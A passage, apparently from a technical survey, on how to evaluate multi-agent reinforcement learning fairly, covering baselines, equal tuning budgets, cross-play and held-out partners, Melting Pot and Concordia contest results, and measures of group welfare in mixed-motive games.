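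A central critic is easier to adapt because each agent can have its own critic that predicts its own reward. MADDPG, an older method with central critics, works this way. But a more accurate critic only helps an agent pursue its own reward, which may mean defecting more skilfully. Training such a critic also requires the agents' owners to pool their data, and two companies with rival negotiating agents might refuse.

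Independent learners can serve unchanged as a selfish baseline, as long as each agent has its own network. Many programs instead train one network on the experience of all agents, with the agent's identity as an input. Papoudakis and colleagues found that this parameter sharing raised average returns in every group of environments except the payoff tables, though not significantly overall, and that it helped more when rewards were rare. In a mixed-motive game, a shared network learns both sides' conventions together, so the agents may agree in a way that separately trained agents would not.

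A mixed-motive comparison could therefore include IPPO with separate networks and individual rewards, the same learner trained on the sum of rewards, and at least one method that reciprocates. The researchers should label the summed-reward learner as having a different objective. It shows roughly how much the group could gain, but it doesn't solve the dilemma.

### What each method is allowed to know

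| Method | Reward used in training | Other information used in training | Information used in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, IPPO | Own or team reward | None | Own history |
| MAPPO | Team reward, or own reward with one critic per agent | Full state or all observations | Own history |
| VDN | Team reward | Teammates' value estimates | Own history |
| QMIX | Team reward | Teammates' value estimates, full state | Own history |
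| LOLA | Own reward | Partner's rewards, parameters and learning step | Own history |
| amTFT | Both agents' rewards | Policies for both agents | Partner's actions and gains, sometimes a simulator |

Variants of the same method can belong in different rows of such a table. The name "LOLA" alone, for example, can refer to a method that is given its partner's parameters or one that has to estimate them.

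If a new method has an advantage that a baseline could also use, the researcher can give it to the baseline. For example, a method whose agents exchange messages should be compared with a baseline that has the same communication channel. If the new method still performs better, the channel alone doesn't explain the result. Some advantages can't be transferred, such as access to a partner's parameters, which an independent learner has no use for. The table of results should at least list these advantages.

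Versions of an environment that share a name can also give agents different information. In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) found a paper in which every agent in a simulated robot saw the whole state, although in the standard version each agent sees only part of it.

### Steps, time and network size

Comparing algorithms after equal numbers of environment steps favours methods that reuse their experience, while comparing them after equal computing time favours methods whose updates need little computation. Papadopoulos and colleagues reported that MAPPO completed the same number of steps three to five times as fast as QMIX in Foraging, the warehouse, Overcooked and two other groups of tasks. With equal computing time on the same machines, MAPPO would have taken three to five times as many steps as QMIX in these tasks, rather than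 the ten times that Papoudakis and colleagues chose. MAPPO was slower than QMIX on tasks with image observations.

These ratios depend on the hardware. On a graphics processor, according to *JaxMARL*, a run on SMAX took 10 minutes with PPO and 60 with Q-learning, and a run in Overcooked took 1 minute with PPO and 10 with Q-learning. Q-learning has to keep its replay buffer in the processor's memory and works well with fewer parallel copies of the game. Instead of choosing one budget, researchers can plot the same learning curves against both steps and hours, and state the hardware they used.

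The step count should include every step a method needs before its final run. For amTFT, this means the steps used to train both the cooperative and the defecting pair, and those used in any simulated games during play.

Comparisons also depend on when training stops. Formanek and colleagues trained two methods on recorded games from a SMAC map, with ten seeds each. After 25,000 updates, a version of QMIX was ahead of a method that copies the recorded actions. By 50,000 updates, the QMIX version had deteriorated and the copying method was ahead. A researcher who chose when to stop after seeing these curves could have reported either method as better.

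Researchers should report the number of parameters in the policies separately from the total number used in training, because critics and mixing networks are discarded afterwards. Ten agents with separate networks have ten times as many policy parameters as ten that share one, but the shared network learns from all ten agents' experience at every step. Network size can also affect behaviour in opposite directions, as it did in Gathering and Wolfpack, so researchers should not assume that a larger network is harmless.

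### How tuning can create a winner

Every method has settings that researchers must choose, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites studies in which these choices mattered more than the algorithm's mathematical properties. In one, SimPLe appeared to beat the older Rainbow method on a set of Atari games, but other researchers later tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger.

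Suppose a baseline and a new method both win 60% of their games on average, whatever their settings. Each tuning score is an average over four seeds and varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A researcher tries 5 settings of the baseline and 100 of the new method, and keeps the best score for each. If the chance variation is normally distributed, the best of 5 scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. The new method therefore seems better by about 1.3 standard deviations, or more than 5 points, even though the two methods are equally good.

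Fresh seeds remove this error. The researcher keeps the chosen settings, retrains each method with seeds that weren't used to choose the settings, and reports only the new scores. Good luck in the earlier runs doesn't carry over, so both methods are expected to score 60%.

They don't make the larger search harmless, however. Suppose the settings really do differ, and their true win rates also have a standard deviation of 4 points around 60%:

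| Expected win rate | Best of 5 settings | Best of 100 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Settings equally good, tuning score | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Settings equally good, fresh seeds | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Settings differ, tuning score | 66.6% | 74.2% |
| Settings differ, fresh seeds | 63.3% | 67.1% |

In the last row, the new method is still almost 4 points ahead because the wider search found a setting that really is better. The baseline could have gained just as much from 100 trials. A fair comparison needs both fresh seeds and equal tuning budgets.

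*Certifying cooperation* (2026) is a good example of equal tuning budgets. Each of its five algorithms got 75 trials in each of three configurations, with four seeds per trial, for a total of 4,500 tuning runs. Agents were trained on 500 layouts, and settings were chosen by their scores on 500 others. The winning score tends to be too high because it is the best of 75, so the final results need new layouts as well as new seeds.

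*Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a different approach to fairness by giving every algorithm the same settings. This saves computation but favours whichever algorithm the settings suit. In the Alem study, Tessera and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method and selected 0.0002 for IPPO and MAPPO but 0.00005 for a variant of VDN, so any shared value would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

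Unequal tuning is also still common. *Coordination Matters* (2026) tuned the learning rates and exploration schedules of IQL, VDN, QMIX and a related method, but ran MAPPO, IPPO and MAA2C with EPyMARL's settings, without tuning them for each environment. If a Q-learning method does better in this comparison, part of its lead may be due to the tuning.

An equal number of trials can be hard to define. EPyMARL's search script tries every combination of the listed values, so with three values per setting, a method with five settings gets 243 trials and a method with two gets 9. A cap on trials or on total computing time prevents this imbalance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends stating the budget in the paper, which lets readers judge it.

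### Weak baselines in offline learning

The best-documented case of weak baselines comes from offline learning, in which agents train only on recorded games. Formanek and colleagues examined five papers from leading conferences and journals. All five included a baseline that adapted CQL, a single-agent method, to several agents, under names such as MACQL or CQL-MA. The papers used these names for different algorithms, and only one paper released its full code. On three SMAC maps, two algorithms that these names could describe performed very differently, and each did better than the other on at least one map.

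They then trained four simple baselines of their own on the papers' original data, with ten seeds and without tuning for each scenario. On 35 of 47 datasets, their best baseline matched or beat the best published result. One baseline, which combines MADDPG with CQL, had performed poorly in several earlier papers. This suggests that the earlier implementations were poor, and that the newer methods outperformed them partly for that reason.

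The figure of 35 needs some care because "matched" includes cases in which a statistical test found no significant difference, which is more likely when results are noisy. Formanek and colleagues also used the better of two baselines for each dataset, though the record they compared it with was also the best of several methods. They could not get the data for some of the papers' experiments. Even so, their baselines often won by a margin too wide for noise alone to explain.

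### Leading methods on unfamiliar tasks

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested eleven algorithms on tasks without opponents. Several had set records on SMAC or on Google Research Football, a simulated football game. Among them were EOI, which rewards agents for developing individual behaviour; EMC, which adds a reward for curiosity; and CDS, which encourages agents to behave differently while sharing useful experience. EOI builds on MAA2C, a simpler relative of MAPPO that uses each batch of play once, and the other two build on QPLEX. It is therefore possible to compare each with the method it was supposed to improve:

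| Task | MAPPO | MAA2C | EOI | QPLEX | EMC | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging: 30×30 grid, 7 agents | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Overcooked: Cramped Room | 280.0 | 286.8 | 280.0 | 86.7 | 0.0 | 186.7 |
| Warehouse: smallest, 4 robots, hard | 17.1 | 6.9 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 27.4 |
| Cooperative Pong | 13.2 | −0.3 | −1.6 | 197.8 | 196.5 | 197.1 |

In the foraging task, MAA2C did well but EOI, which builds on it, failed almost completely, so the addition apparently did harm. EMC also failed, but so did QPLEX, which it builds on, so EMC's addition may not be the cause. CDS had the highest score of these six in the warehouse. The standard baselines also did poorly on some tasks, as MAPPO and MAA2C did in Cooperative Pong.

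The study supports testing on more kinds of task, but it can't show that the newer algorithms are at fault. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran them with the settings their inventors had recommended for difficult tasks, and ran the older methods with EPyMARL's defaults. They report that preliminary tests found no significant differences, and that they scored only the best policy of each run. But bad tuning can still hold back the best policy of a run, and settings chosen for SMAC may have been wrong for a foraging task. Parameter sharing also made the comparison uneven, because every algorithm used it except HAPPO, a variant of MAPPO. HAPPO scored zero on six of the seven foraging tasks, where rewards are rare and sharing helps most.

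Some of the scores also seem to come from fewer runs than the five seeds the study describes. The published score for QPLEX in Cramped Room, 86.7 with a spread of 122.6, is exactly what three runs with scores of 260, 0 and 0 would give. The algorithms also needed very different amounts of computing time. In the warehouse, EMC took an average of 19 days to train and MAA2C took nine hours.

### What four repositories standardise

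| Repository | Learning methods | Rewards | What stays the same across comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPyMARL | Nine, from all three families | Added into one, in the version Agents Lab describes | Algorithm code, default settings, search script |
| BenchMARL | Nine, including central and independent versions of three methods | Shared or separate, depending on the environment | Settings files, experiment structure, plots and statistics |
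| *JaxMARL* | Five: IPPO, MAPPO, IQL, VDN, QMIX | One per agent | Environment interface and versions, evaluation scripts |
| marltoolbox | LOLA and the algorithms built into RLlib | One per agent | RLlib's training interface |

EPyMARL makes it easy to change one detail of an algorithm at a time, such as parameter sharing or the type of critic. For example, replacing one line in an independent learner's settings file turns it into MAA2C.

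BenchMARL goes further by standardizing the whole experiment. In tests on three robot tasks, Bettini and colleagues found that methods with central critics did best and Q-learning methods did worst. Although all the methods shared an interface, the Q-learning methods had to use a different version of the tasks, with discrete actions. Bettini and colleagues suggest that this may have hurt the Q-learning results, because robots are easier to control with continuous actions.

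The main advantage of JaxMARL is speed, which makes it practical to tune all algorithms equally. On a small MPE game it completed 1,024 QMIX runs in 198 seconds, while the older PyMARL took an hour and ten minutes for a single run. But the two QMIX implementations use different optimisers, the components that turn errors into changes to the network. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* cites a case in which changing the optimiser alone significantly improved a related algorithm. SMAX also has different opponents and rewards from SMAC. Scores for "QMIX on 3s5z" from the two repositories are therefore not comparable.

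None of this helps mixed-motive research much. BenchMARL includes 49 Melting Pot tasks and JaxMARL includes the Coin Game and STORM, but neither lists a reciprocating method among its baselines. For games with separate rewards, *JaxMARL* recommends testing on at least the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Matching Pennies versions of STORM. Matching Pennies is a game of pure conflict, so a method could meet this standard after being tested on only one social dilemma and no bargaining problems.

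### Why LOLA doesn't fit the usual interface

marltoolbox, a collection of tools for research on bargaining between learning agents, does include LOLA. Its installation instructions set up Python 3.8.5 by default but require Python 3.6 for LOLA. That may only reflect old software, but LOLA also conflicts with the way most repositories organise training.

A typical interface gives each learner a batch of its own observations, actions and rewards, and the learner returns an updated policy. It doesn't need to know which algorithm its partners use. LOLA's update requires much more:

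- the partner's current parameters and rewards, or estimates of them;
- the partner's learning rule and step size, so that the agent can simulate its next update;
- a way to calculate how the agent's own parameters affect that update, which means differentiating through the partner's learning;
- a fixed order of updates, since the result changes if the partner has already moved.

The usual training objectives don't work for the third item, because they give the right direction for an ordinary update but generally give the wrong answer when differentiated a second time. The simulation also has to match how the partner learns. LOLA assumes that the partner directly follows the gradient of its own value, which an agent trained by Q-learning doesn't do. In a group of n agents, each would have to simulate the other n − 1, so a seven-player game such as Cleanup would need 42 simulated updates per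 round.

A repository can avoid most of these difficulties by treating a pair of LOLA agents as one training procedure that returns two policies. The procedure can use any information it needs internally, as long as the repository lists that information. During play, the two policies map observations to actions like any others, so the common interface can support evaluation even where it can't support learning.

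## Choosing the partners that agents are tested with

After training, researchers can use a repository to pair any policy with any partner, and their choice of partner determines which failures a score can reveal. The four main options are the partners an agent trained with, partners from other runs of the same method, held-out partners that the agent never met in training, and an opponent trained to exploit the finished policy.

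### Partners from the same run

Self-play tests whether training found a good joint plan at all. It takes almost no extra work because the partners already exist. If a method scores badly in self-play, it has a learning problem that other partners won't fix.

Agents may score well in self-play by using a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example from Hanabi, in which an agent hints "blue" to make its partner play the leftmost card. This works between agents that trained together, but a new partner learns from the hint only which of its cards are blue. Agents with such a code can score as well in self-play as agents that reason about what a hint implies.

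### Partners from other runs of the same method

Cross-play pairs agents from different training runs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), which presents a way to train agents without arbitrary conventions, arranges the results in a grid with a row and a column for each run. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the average of the other cells is the cross-play score. The paper also reports this average without the worst run. With ten runs, one failed run affects 18 of the 90 off-diagonal cells, so it can lower the average considerably. The full average is still useful because only it includes the risk that a developer ends up with the bad run.

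In games with more than two players, evaluators must also decide how many of the agents come from different training runs. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that three-player Hanabi was harder for agents from three different runs than for two copies of one agent playing with a third from another run, and it reports results for the harder setting.

An invented bargaining game shows what cross-play can detect. In each of ten rounds, two agents choose how to divide ten points. They can give the first agent 8 and the second 2, give each 5, or give the first 2 and the second 8. If they choose different divisions, neither gets anything that round. A researcher trains three pairs, and each settles on a different division. The totals over ten rounds are as follows, with the first agent's points listed first:

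| | Second agent, run 1 | Second agent, run 2 | Second agent, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent, run 1** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent, run 2** | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent, run 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 20, 80 |

Each training pair shares all 100 points, so self-play makes the three runs look perfect. The other six pairings earn nothing.

Now suppose the researcher adds a second agent that always gives way. It chooses the equal division in the first round and then copies whatever its partner chose in the round before:

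| | Yielding agent |
|---|---|
| **First agent, run 1** | 72, 18 |
| **First agent, run 2** | 50, 50 |
| **First agent, run 3** | 18, 72 |

With this partner, the average total is 93 instead of 0. The yielding agent gets credit for agreeing quickly, whatever the terms. Its own average of 47 looks respectable only because the generous first agent from run 3 offsets the greedy one from run 1.

Cross-play can also miss conventions that all runs of one program share. The runs have the same network design, list the actions in the same order and use the same minor settings, and any of these might lead them to the same arbitrary choice. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) therefore proposes cross-play between implementations. Researchers train several implementations of one algorithm, discard those with poor self-play scores, and pair agents from the rest. Pairing agents from two laboratories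 that wrote their own code for the same agreed algorithm would be a similar test.

Agents can also be tested with partners trained by a different algorithm. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) paired agents across methods, using three seeds per method. Its agent, R3D2, trained only in self-play, but it coordinated better with several other methods' agents than did agents from methods designed for play with strangers. Testing each method's agents only with each other would not have shown this.

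### Held-out partners

A held-out partner may imitate people, follow a script or have learned from a different reward. Researchers can build a set of these partners once and use it to test every method, as long as nobody trains agents with them.

If eight of ten test partners behave alike, an agent that can handle only that behaviour will score well. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) avoids this by training an approximate best response to each candidate partner and selecting the partners whose best responses differ most. Comparing the partners' own behaviour would not be enough, because partners that behave differently may still require the same response. In Overcooked, for example, a cook who stands in a corner and one who paces up and down both leave all the work to their teammate.

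*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) used this procedure to choose 12 partners per kitchen from 60 candidates. It counted events in the play of each best response and chose the set whose similarity matrix had the largest determinant. For two partners whose best responses have similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². This is 0.99 if s is 0.1 but 0.19 if s is 0.9, so the procedure tends to leave out near-duplicates.

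Researchers also need to check that the test partners are new to the agents. *CooT* (2025), which trains agents to adapt to a partner during play, compared its training and test partners on 10,000 random game states. The training partners' choices of action diverged more from the test partners' (0.33) than a random policy's did (0.30). The ranking of *CooT* and its three strongest competitors also remained stable with two other sets of partners, drawn at random. The stable ranking is better evidence than the comparison of actions, because random states may include many that never occur in play.

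Even a varied set can miss a weakness that none of its members happens to trigger.

### An opponent trained against the frozen policy

A researcher can search for such weaknesses by freezing the policy and training a new agent against it, rewarding the new agent only for its own payoff. Because the policy is frozen, training the new agent is an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

Suppose the rules of the bargaining game also allow a division of 9 and 1, which none of the three runs settled on. An exploiter in the first position can learn to insist on it, which earns 81 points and leaves the yielding agent with 9. Two yielding agents would each have earned 50, so the exploiter gains 31 points and the yielding agent loses 41. The first agent from run 1 always insists on 8 points, so an exploiter's best response is to accept the remaining 2, as that agent's training partner did.

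The stubborn agent therefore looks safe against an exploiter but very poor in cross-play, while the opposite is true of the yielding agent. A repository should include both tests, especially for bargaining problems, where a flexible agent can let a stubborn partner get its way.

Researchers should report the payoffs of both agents, because an exploiter may get its highest payoff by cooperating. This can happen in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if the frozen policy retaliates against defection. In a team task, the exploiter shares the frozen policy's reward and can't gain by harming it, so the procedure just trains a partner that is well adapted to that policy.

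If the exploiter gains nothing, the policy may be robust or the exploiter may have learned badly. Several exploiters, trained from different seeds and preferably with different algorithms, give stronger evidence, and researchers should report the result from the most successful one. This takes a lot of computation because researchers have to train new exploiters for every policy they test. Exploitability also measures the worst case, so a policy that scores badly may still do well with the partners it actually meets.

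### Melting Pot's protocol

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a large suite of tests with held-out partners. They give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The cars have to work in both cases. The protocol has five steps:

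1. The researcher trains agents on a substrate, which is the game without any particular players: the map, the objects and the rules. Training time is unlimited, and any method is allowed.
2. Training produces a focal population, the set of policies under test. The evaluation program draws a policy from this set independently for each focal player, so the agents can't rely on a fixed division of labour.
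3. Melting Pot's designers supply a background population of trained agents, called bots. They decide how a bot should behave, reward it for particular events during training, and sometimes combine several learned behaviours with simple rules. In Cleanup, for example, one bot cleans only when others do. The designers then observe each bot for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't do what they intended.
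4. A substrate combined with a background population makes a scenario, which researchers may use only for testing. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority. In visitor mode, bots are the majority.
5. The score is the average reward of the focal agents, R̄ = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ, where m is their number and the sum runs over them alone. The bots' rewards don't count.

Resident mode can show whether a cooperative group copes with a few free riders. Visitor mode can show whether newcomers learn an established group's habits, such as taking turns at the river. Another test, called universalization, fills every position with copies of a single policy. An agent that always leaves the cleaning to others might do well as a visitor to a group that cleans, but seven copies of it would have no apples to eat because none of them would clean.

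### Results from the first two versions

The 2021 suite had 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods: A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. They trained a selfish version of each, which learned from individual rewards, and a prosocial version, which learned from the group's average reward. Every agent trained for a billion steps.

Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones with unfamiliar partners. In Melting Pot's versions of Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, prosocial A3C and OPRE matched their selfish counterparts in self-play, but with the bots they scored closer to a random agent. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random play. The bots also earned more on average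 with prosocial agents, which the main score doesn't reflect.

In one chemistry game, OPRE did well in self-play and in the other scenarios but badly when copies of one policy filled every position, because some agents had specialised and depended on others to do the rest of the work.

These results come from only one training run per method and substrate, so the evidence for any single game is limited. *Melting Pot 2.0*, released in 2022, used three runs. It more than doubled the number of substrates, to over 50, and more than tripled the number of scenarios, to over 250. It also added full support for asymmetric games by giving players roles, each with its own observations and actions. For example, a bargaining game can have separate roles for Bach fans and Stravinsky fans.

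In 2021, V-MPO ranked first, followed by OPRE and A3C. In version 2.0, A3C came first under the new name ACB, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. *Melting Pot 2.0* attributes A3C's rise mainly to PopArt, a component that rescales rewards, which only V-MPO had used in 2021. Prosocial agents still did worse overall, but they now had the best results in a version of Stag Hunt as well as in Cleanup. The general warning about training for collective reward therefore still applied in the larger suite, although results for particular games could change.

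The Melting Pot papers also use "exploiter" for an agent that trains directly on a test scenario with the bots as its partners, rather than against the policy under test. Its reward sets a rough upper limit and a random agent's reward sets a lower one, so most scores fall between 0 and 1. In version 2.0, these exploiters did no better than random in 16 scenarios, though results in five of them improved after the designers switched to a different learning method. According to the 2021 paper, exploiters failed in Cleanup because they learned selfishly in a game that required cooperation. In one type of kitchen scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the competent bots' way. A score near 1 on scenarios like these doesn't show that an agent has learned to cooperate.

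### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

A public contest tested whether other researchers could do better. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that it attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. Entrants had to submit agents for four substrates:

- Cleanup, with seven players.
- Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, with eight players.
- Territory: Rooms, in which nine players claim walls for reward and can break into one another's rooms or remove one another from the game.
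- Allelopathic Harvest, in which 16 players plant and eat berries. Berries ripen faster if most plants have the same colour, but the players prefer different colours, so the game contains a bargaining problem.

Teams first worked with 22 public scenarios whose bots they could inspect. They then had ten days to adjust their agents using scores from 12 hidden scenarios, and finally chose up to three submissions for a test on all 51 hidden scenarios. The benchmark to beat was the best result from *Melting Pot 2.0*:

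| Phase | Scenarios | Teams | Teams above the best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 hidden | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 hidden | 23 | 8 |

The number of successful teams was the same with hidden partners as with public ones. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much each team's score changed, and most of the original teams had dropped out. The hidden scenarios were also less novel than "hidden" suggests. AIcrowd (2023), which hosted the contest, told entrants that the practice scenarios came from the same distribution as the final ones, and the 51 final scenarios included all 12 practice scenarios. The organisers later suspected that the final scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had intended.

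The winning team wrote separate rules for each game instead of using learning, and refined them by watching how they performed. Other successful teams used reward shaping (extra rewards for useful behaviour), value decomposition with VDN, or independent learners with carefully tuned rewards.

The winner's agents could also recognise one another. In Cleanup, they lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the others went to harvest apples. In Territory: Rooms, each agent began with a fixed sequence of moves and treated a neighbour as a stranger if it didn't do the same. Videos of the contest entries showed focal agents using such recognition against the bots. In one, two focal agents removed the only bot from the game and then shared its territory. In a Cleanup scenario with reciprocating bots, focal agents identified one another, started cleaning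 so that the bots would join in, and then went to eat apples while the bots cleaned.

The contest measured only the focal agents' reward, so these strategies scored well. High-scoring teams often left the bots with low rewards, especially when the teams used hand-written rules. Trivedi and colleagues said they had not anticipated how such rules could exploit the difference between focal agents and bots. They recommended more varied scenarios and additional measures of the group's welfare. They still regarded Melting Pot as unsolved because most scenarios left much room for improvement.

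The recognition signals also expose a weakness in the protocol. A resident scenario contains several agents from the same entry, so it partly measures self-play. Maintainers could reduce the advantage this gives by filling the focal positions with agents from several methods, but the result would then be less informative about any one method.

### Language-model agents in Concordia

The 2024 successor contest replaced gridworlds with stories. Agents spoke and acted in ordinary language, and another language model, the Game Master, determined what happened (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). All entries ran on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters. Entrants supplied the code around it, which could manage the agent's memory, do calculations and prompt the model to reason about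 other players.

The five settings were a reality show built from games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, a group of friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents could be residents or visitors. The final test used 14 held-out scenarios that changed the time, place, number of players and partners.

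The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. The average approached 0.9 in one scenario but was low in most others. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents needed to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. It is hard to tell which skill caused the difficulty because there were only 14 scenarios and many had several labels. Agents also lost sight of their goals, made selfish decisions or didn't follow their intended strategy.

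Several entrants reported much higher scores in the development scenarios than in the final ones. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the results may therefore reflect overfitting rather than a limit on what language models can do. The contest also used a single small model from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

In the last stage, the five highest-rated entries and the baseline played one another. Their ranks by Elo, a rating based on wins and losses, changed as follows:

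| Agent | Rank in the held-out scenarios, of 26 | Rank against the other finalists, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 2 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 3 |
| super_agent | 3 | 4 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 5 |
| megamind | 1 | 6 |

The agent that did best in the held-out scenarios came last among the finalists, behind the baseline. Its exact position is uncertain because three other ranking rules placed it fourth, but the same agent won under all four rules. The winner looked for common ground among the other agents while tracking its own expected profit. Megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. In this tournament, success with the organisers' partners didn't predict success with other teams' agents, though a tournament of six agents can't show that these strategies caused the reversal.

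### The objection to a fixed background population

Choosing how the bots behave can build a view of good conduct into the test. In one Allelopathic Harvest scenario, for example, four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that tend to plant green ones. *Melting Pot 2.0* says that the focal agents must accept the green convention. In another scenario, the focal agents are the majority, and the paper says they should punish visitors who plant too many berries of the wrong colour. An agent can therefore score well by conforming as a newcomer and enforcing conformity as a resident, although other people might want a minority to hold out for a compromise.

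Smith and colleagues made the same kind of judgement more openly when they designed Concordia's scenarios, dividing the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. This avoids having to compare one agent's welfare with another's, but their classification then helps determine the score.

Designers can answer that a test needs partners whose behaviour they understand. If a focal agent does badly among bots that retaliate after one defection, a researcher has some idea why. Melting Pot also scores agents on the rewards they earn, so they don't have to imitate the designers' idea of a good player. But the bots' reactions still determine which behaviour earns rewards. If no bot ever responds to a proposal for compromise, an agent can't gain by proposing one.

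The other part of the objection is that entrants can learn the bots' habits. The public scenarios for Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena included bots that tolerate one defection and retaliate after the second. An agent whose designer knows this can defect once without punishment. One team in the contest thought the ideal policy would cooperate with its own agents and defect against all the bots, but ran out of time to train one. In Concordia, two entries tried to detect copies of themselves, but they finished 20th and 23rd.

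More varied partners make it harder to succeed with one learned habit. *ZSC-Eval*'s selection method helps, but only if the pool of candidates is broad. Allelopathic Harvest has a second visitor scenario, in which the bots tend to plant red, but the visitors prefer red too, so it also rewards conformity. Bots that change their planting when enough others hold out, or that alternate between colours, would give agents a reason to try something other than conforming. Designers with different views of fairness could each contribute some bots.

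Hiding the test partners prevents entrants from writing rules for a particular bot, but entrants can still gradually learn what works from repeated feedback. To limit this, a repository can cap the number of scored submissions and keep the final partners separate from those used for practice. AIcrowd removed sample videos from the public leaderboard so that entrants couldn't copy one another's behaviour. Hiding the partners doesn't help much, though, if they follow the same few patterns as the public ones.

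Updating the partners addresses both problems. Leibo and colleagues proposed adding the latest trained agents to Melting Pot's background populations as learning methods improve, and Concordia's final used the contestants' own agents as partners. Such agents reflect the ideas of several teams, not just the organisers', although Concordia's all ran on the same language model and may have behaved similarly as a result. Scores obtained with new partners can't be compared with older ones, so maintainers can keep the frozen policies of earlier methods and retest them with each new set of partners.

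## Scoring cooperation and reporting uncertainty

To compare two methods, researchers have to combine the agents' rewards into a few numbers and estimate how much those numbers would change with new training runs. In a mixed-motive game, the choice of measure can determine which method ranks higher.

### Five measures of the same outcome

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) argues that no single number can adequately describe how a group with mixed motives is doing, and it introduces several. Efficiency is the sum of all agents' rewards per time step. Equality uses the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. For N agents with total rewards R₁ to R_N, it is

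E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ),

which is 1 if all agents earn the same. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect rewards, so it is low for a group that strips a resource early. Researchers can add the reward of the worst-off agent and, as in Melting Pot, the average reward of the agents under test.

In a hypothetical apple-picking game of 1,000 steps, two agents trained with the method under test share an orchard with two fixed partners. Method A's agents leave enough apples for the trees to recover. They each earn a reward of 14, while the partners earn 40 and 32. Method B's agents pick whatever they can reach and earn 20 each, while the partners earn 12 each.

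| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 100 | 64 | A |
| Average reward of the tested agents | 14 | 20 | B |
| Equality | 0.76 | 0.88 | B |
| Reward of the worst-off agent | 14 | 12 | A |
| Average time step of rewards | 490 | 310 | A |

Method A does more for the group's welfare, but method B would rank first on a leaderboard that counts only the tested agents. Method B also scores higher on equality, although its worst-off agents earn less than method A's. The equality score doesn't depend on how much there is to share, so four agents with one apple each would get a perfect score.

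Such conflicts also occur in published results. *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (2020) compared learning algorithms in a simulated water system. When all agents cooperated, an algorithm called NeurComm produced less equal rewards than the other algorithms with communication, but a higher total reward and greater sustainability.

Researchers also need to be careful when using some of these measures to compare different games. If rewards can't be negative, the lowest possible equality score is 1/N, when one of N agents earns everything. That is 0.5 with two agents and 0.14 with seven. In the Coin Game, where rewards can be negative, Good Shepherd's average rewards of 5.44 for itself and −4.17 for its partner would give an equality of −2.78. The sustainability measure can also mislead, because agents that take half the episode to find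 their first apple will collect their rewards late without having conserved anything. A count of the apples left at the end would reveal this.

### A score for games with several fair outcomes

Stastny and colleagues needed a score for bargaining problems, in which no single welfare function has an obvious claim to be the right one. They chose a set W of welfare functions and a disagreement outcome d, which represents a failure to cooperate. For each function w, they divided the agents' gain over disagreement by the largest possible gain, and then took the highest of these ratios:

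score(π) = max over w in W of [w(π) − w(d)] / [w* − w(d)],

where w* is the highest value of w that any joint policy can reach.

In the asymmetric concert game, the highest possible sum of payoffs is 5, the highest possible minimum payoff is 2, and both agents get 0 if they disagree. LOLA agents from different training runs averaged payoffs of (1.30, 0.70). The ratio is 2.00/5 = 0.40 when the welfare function is the sum and 0.70/2 = 0.35 when it is the minimum. The score is the larger ratio, 0.40.

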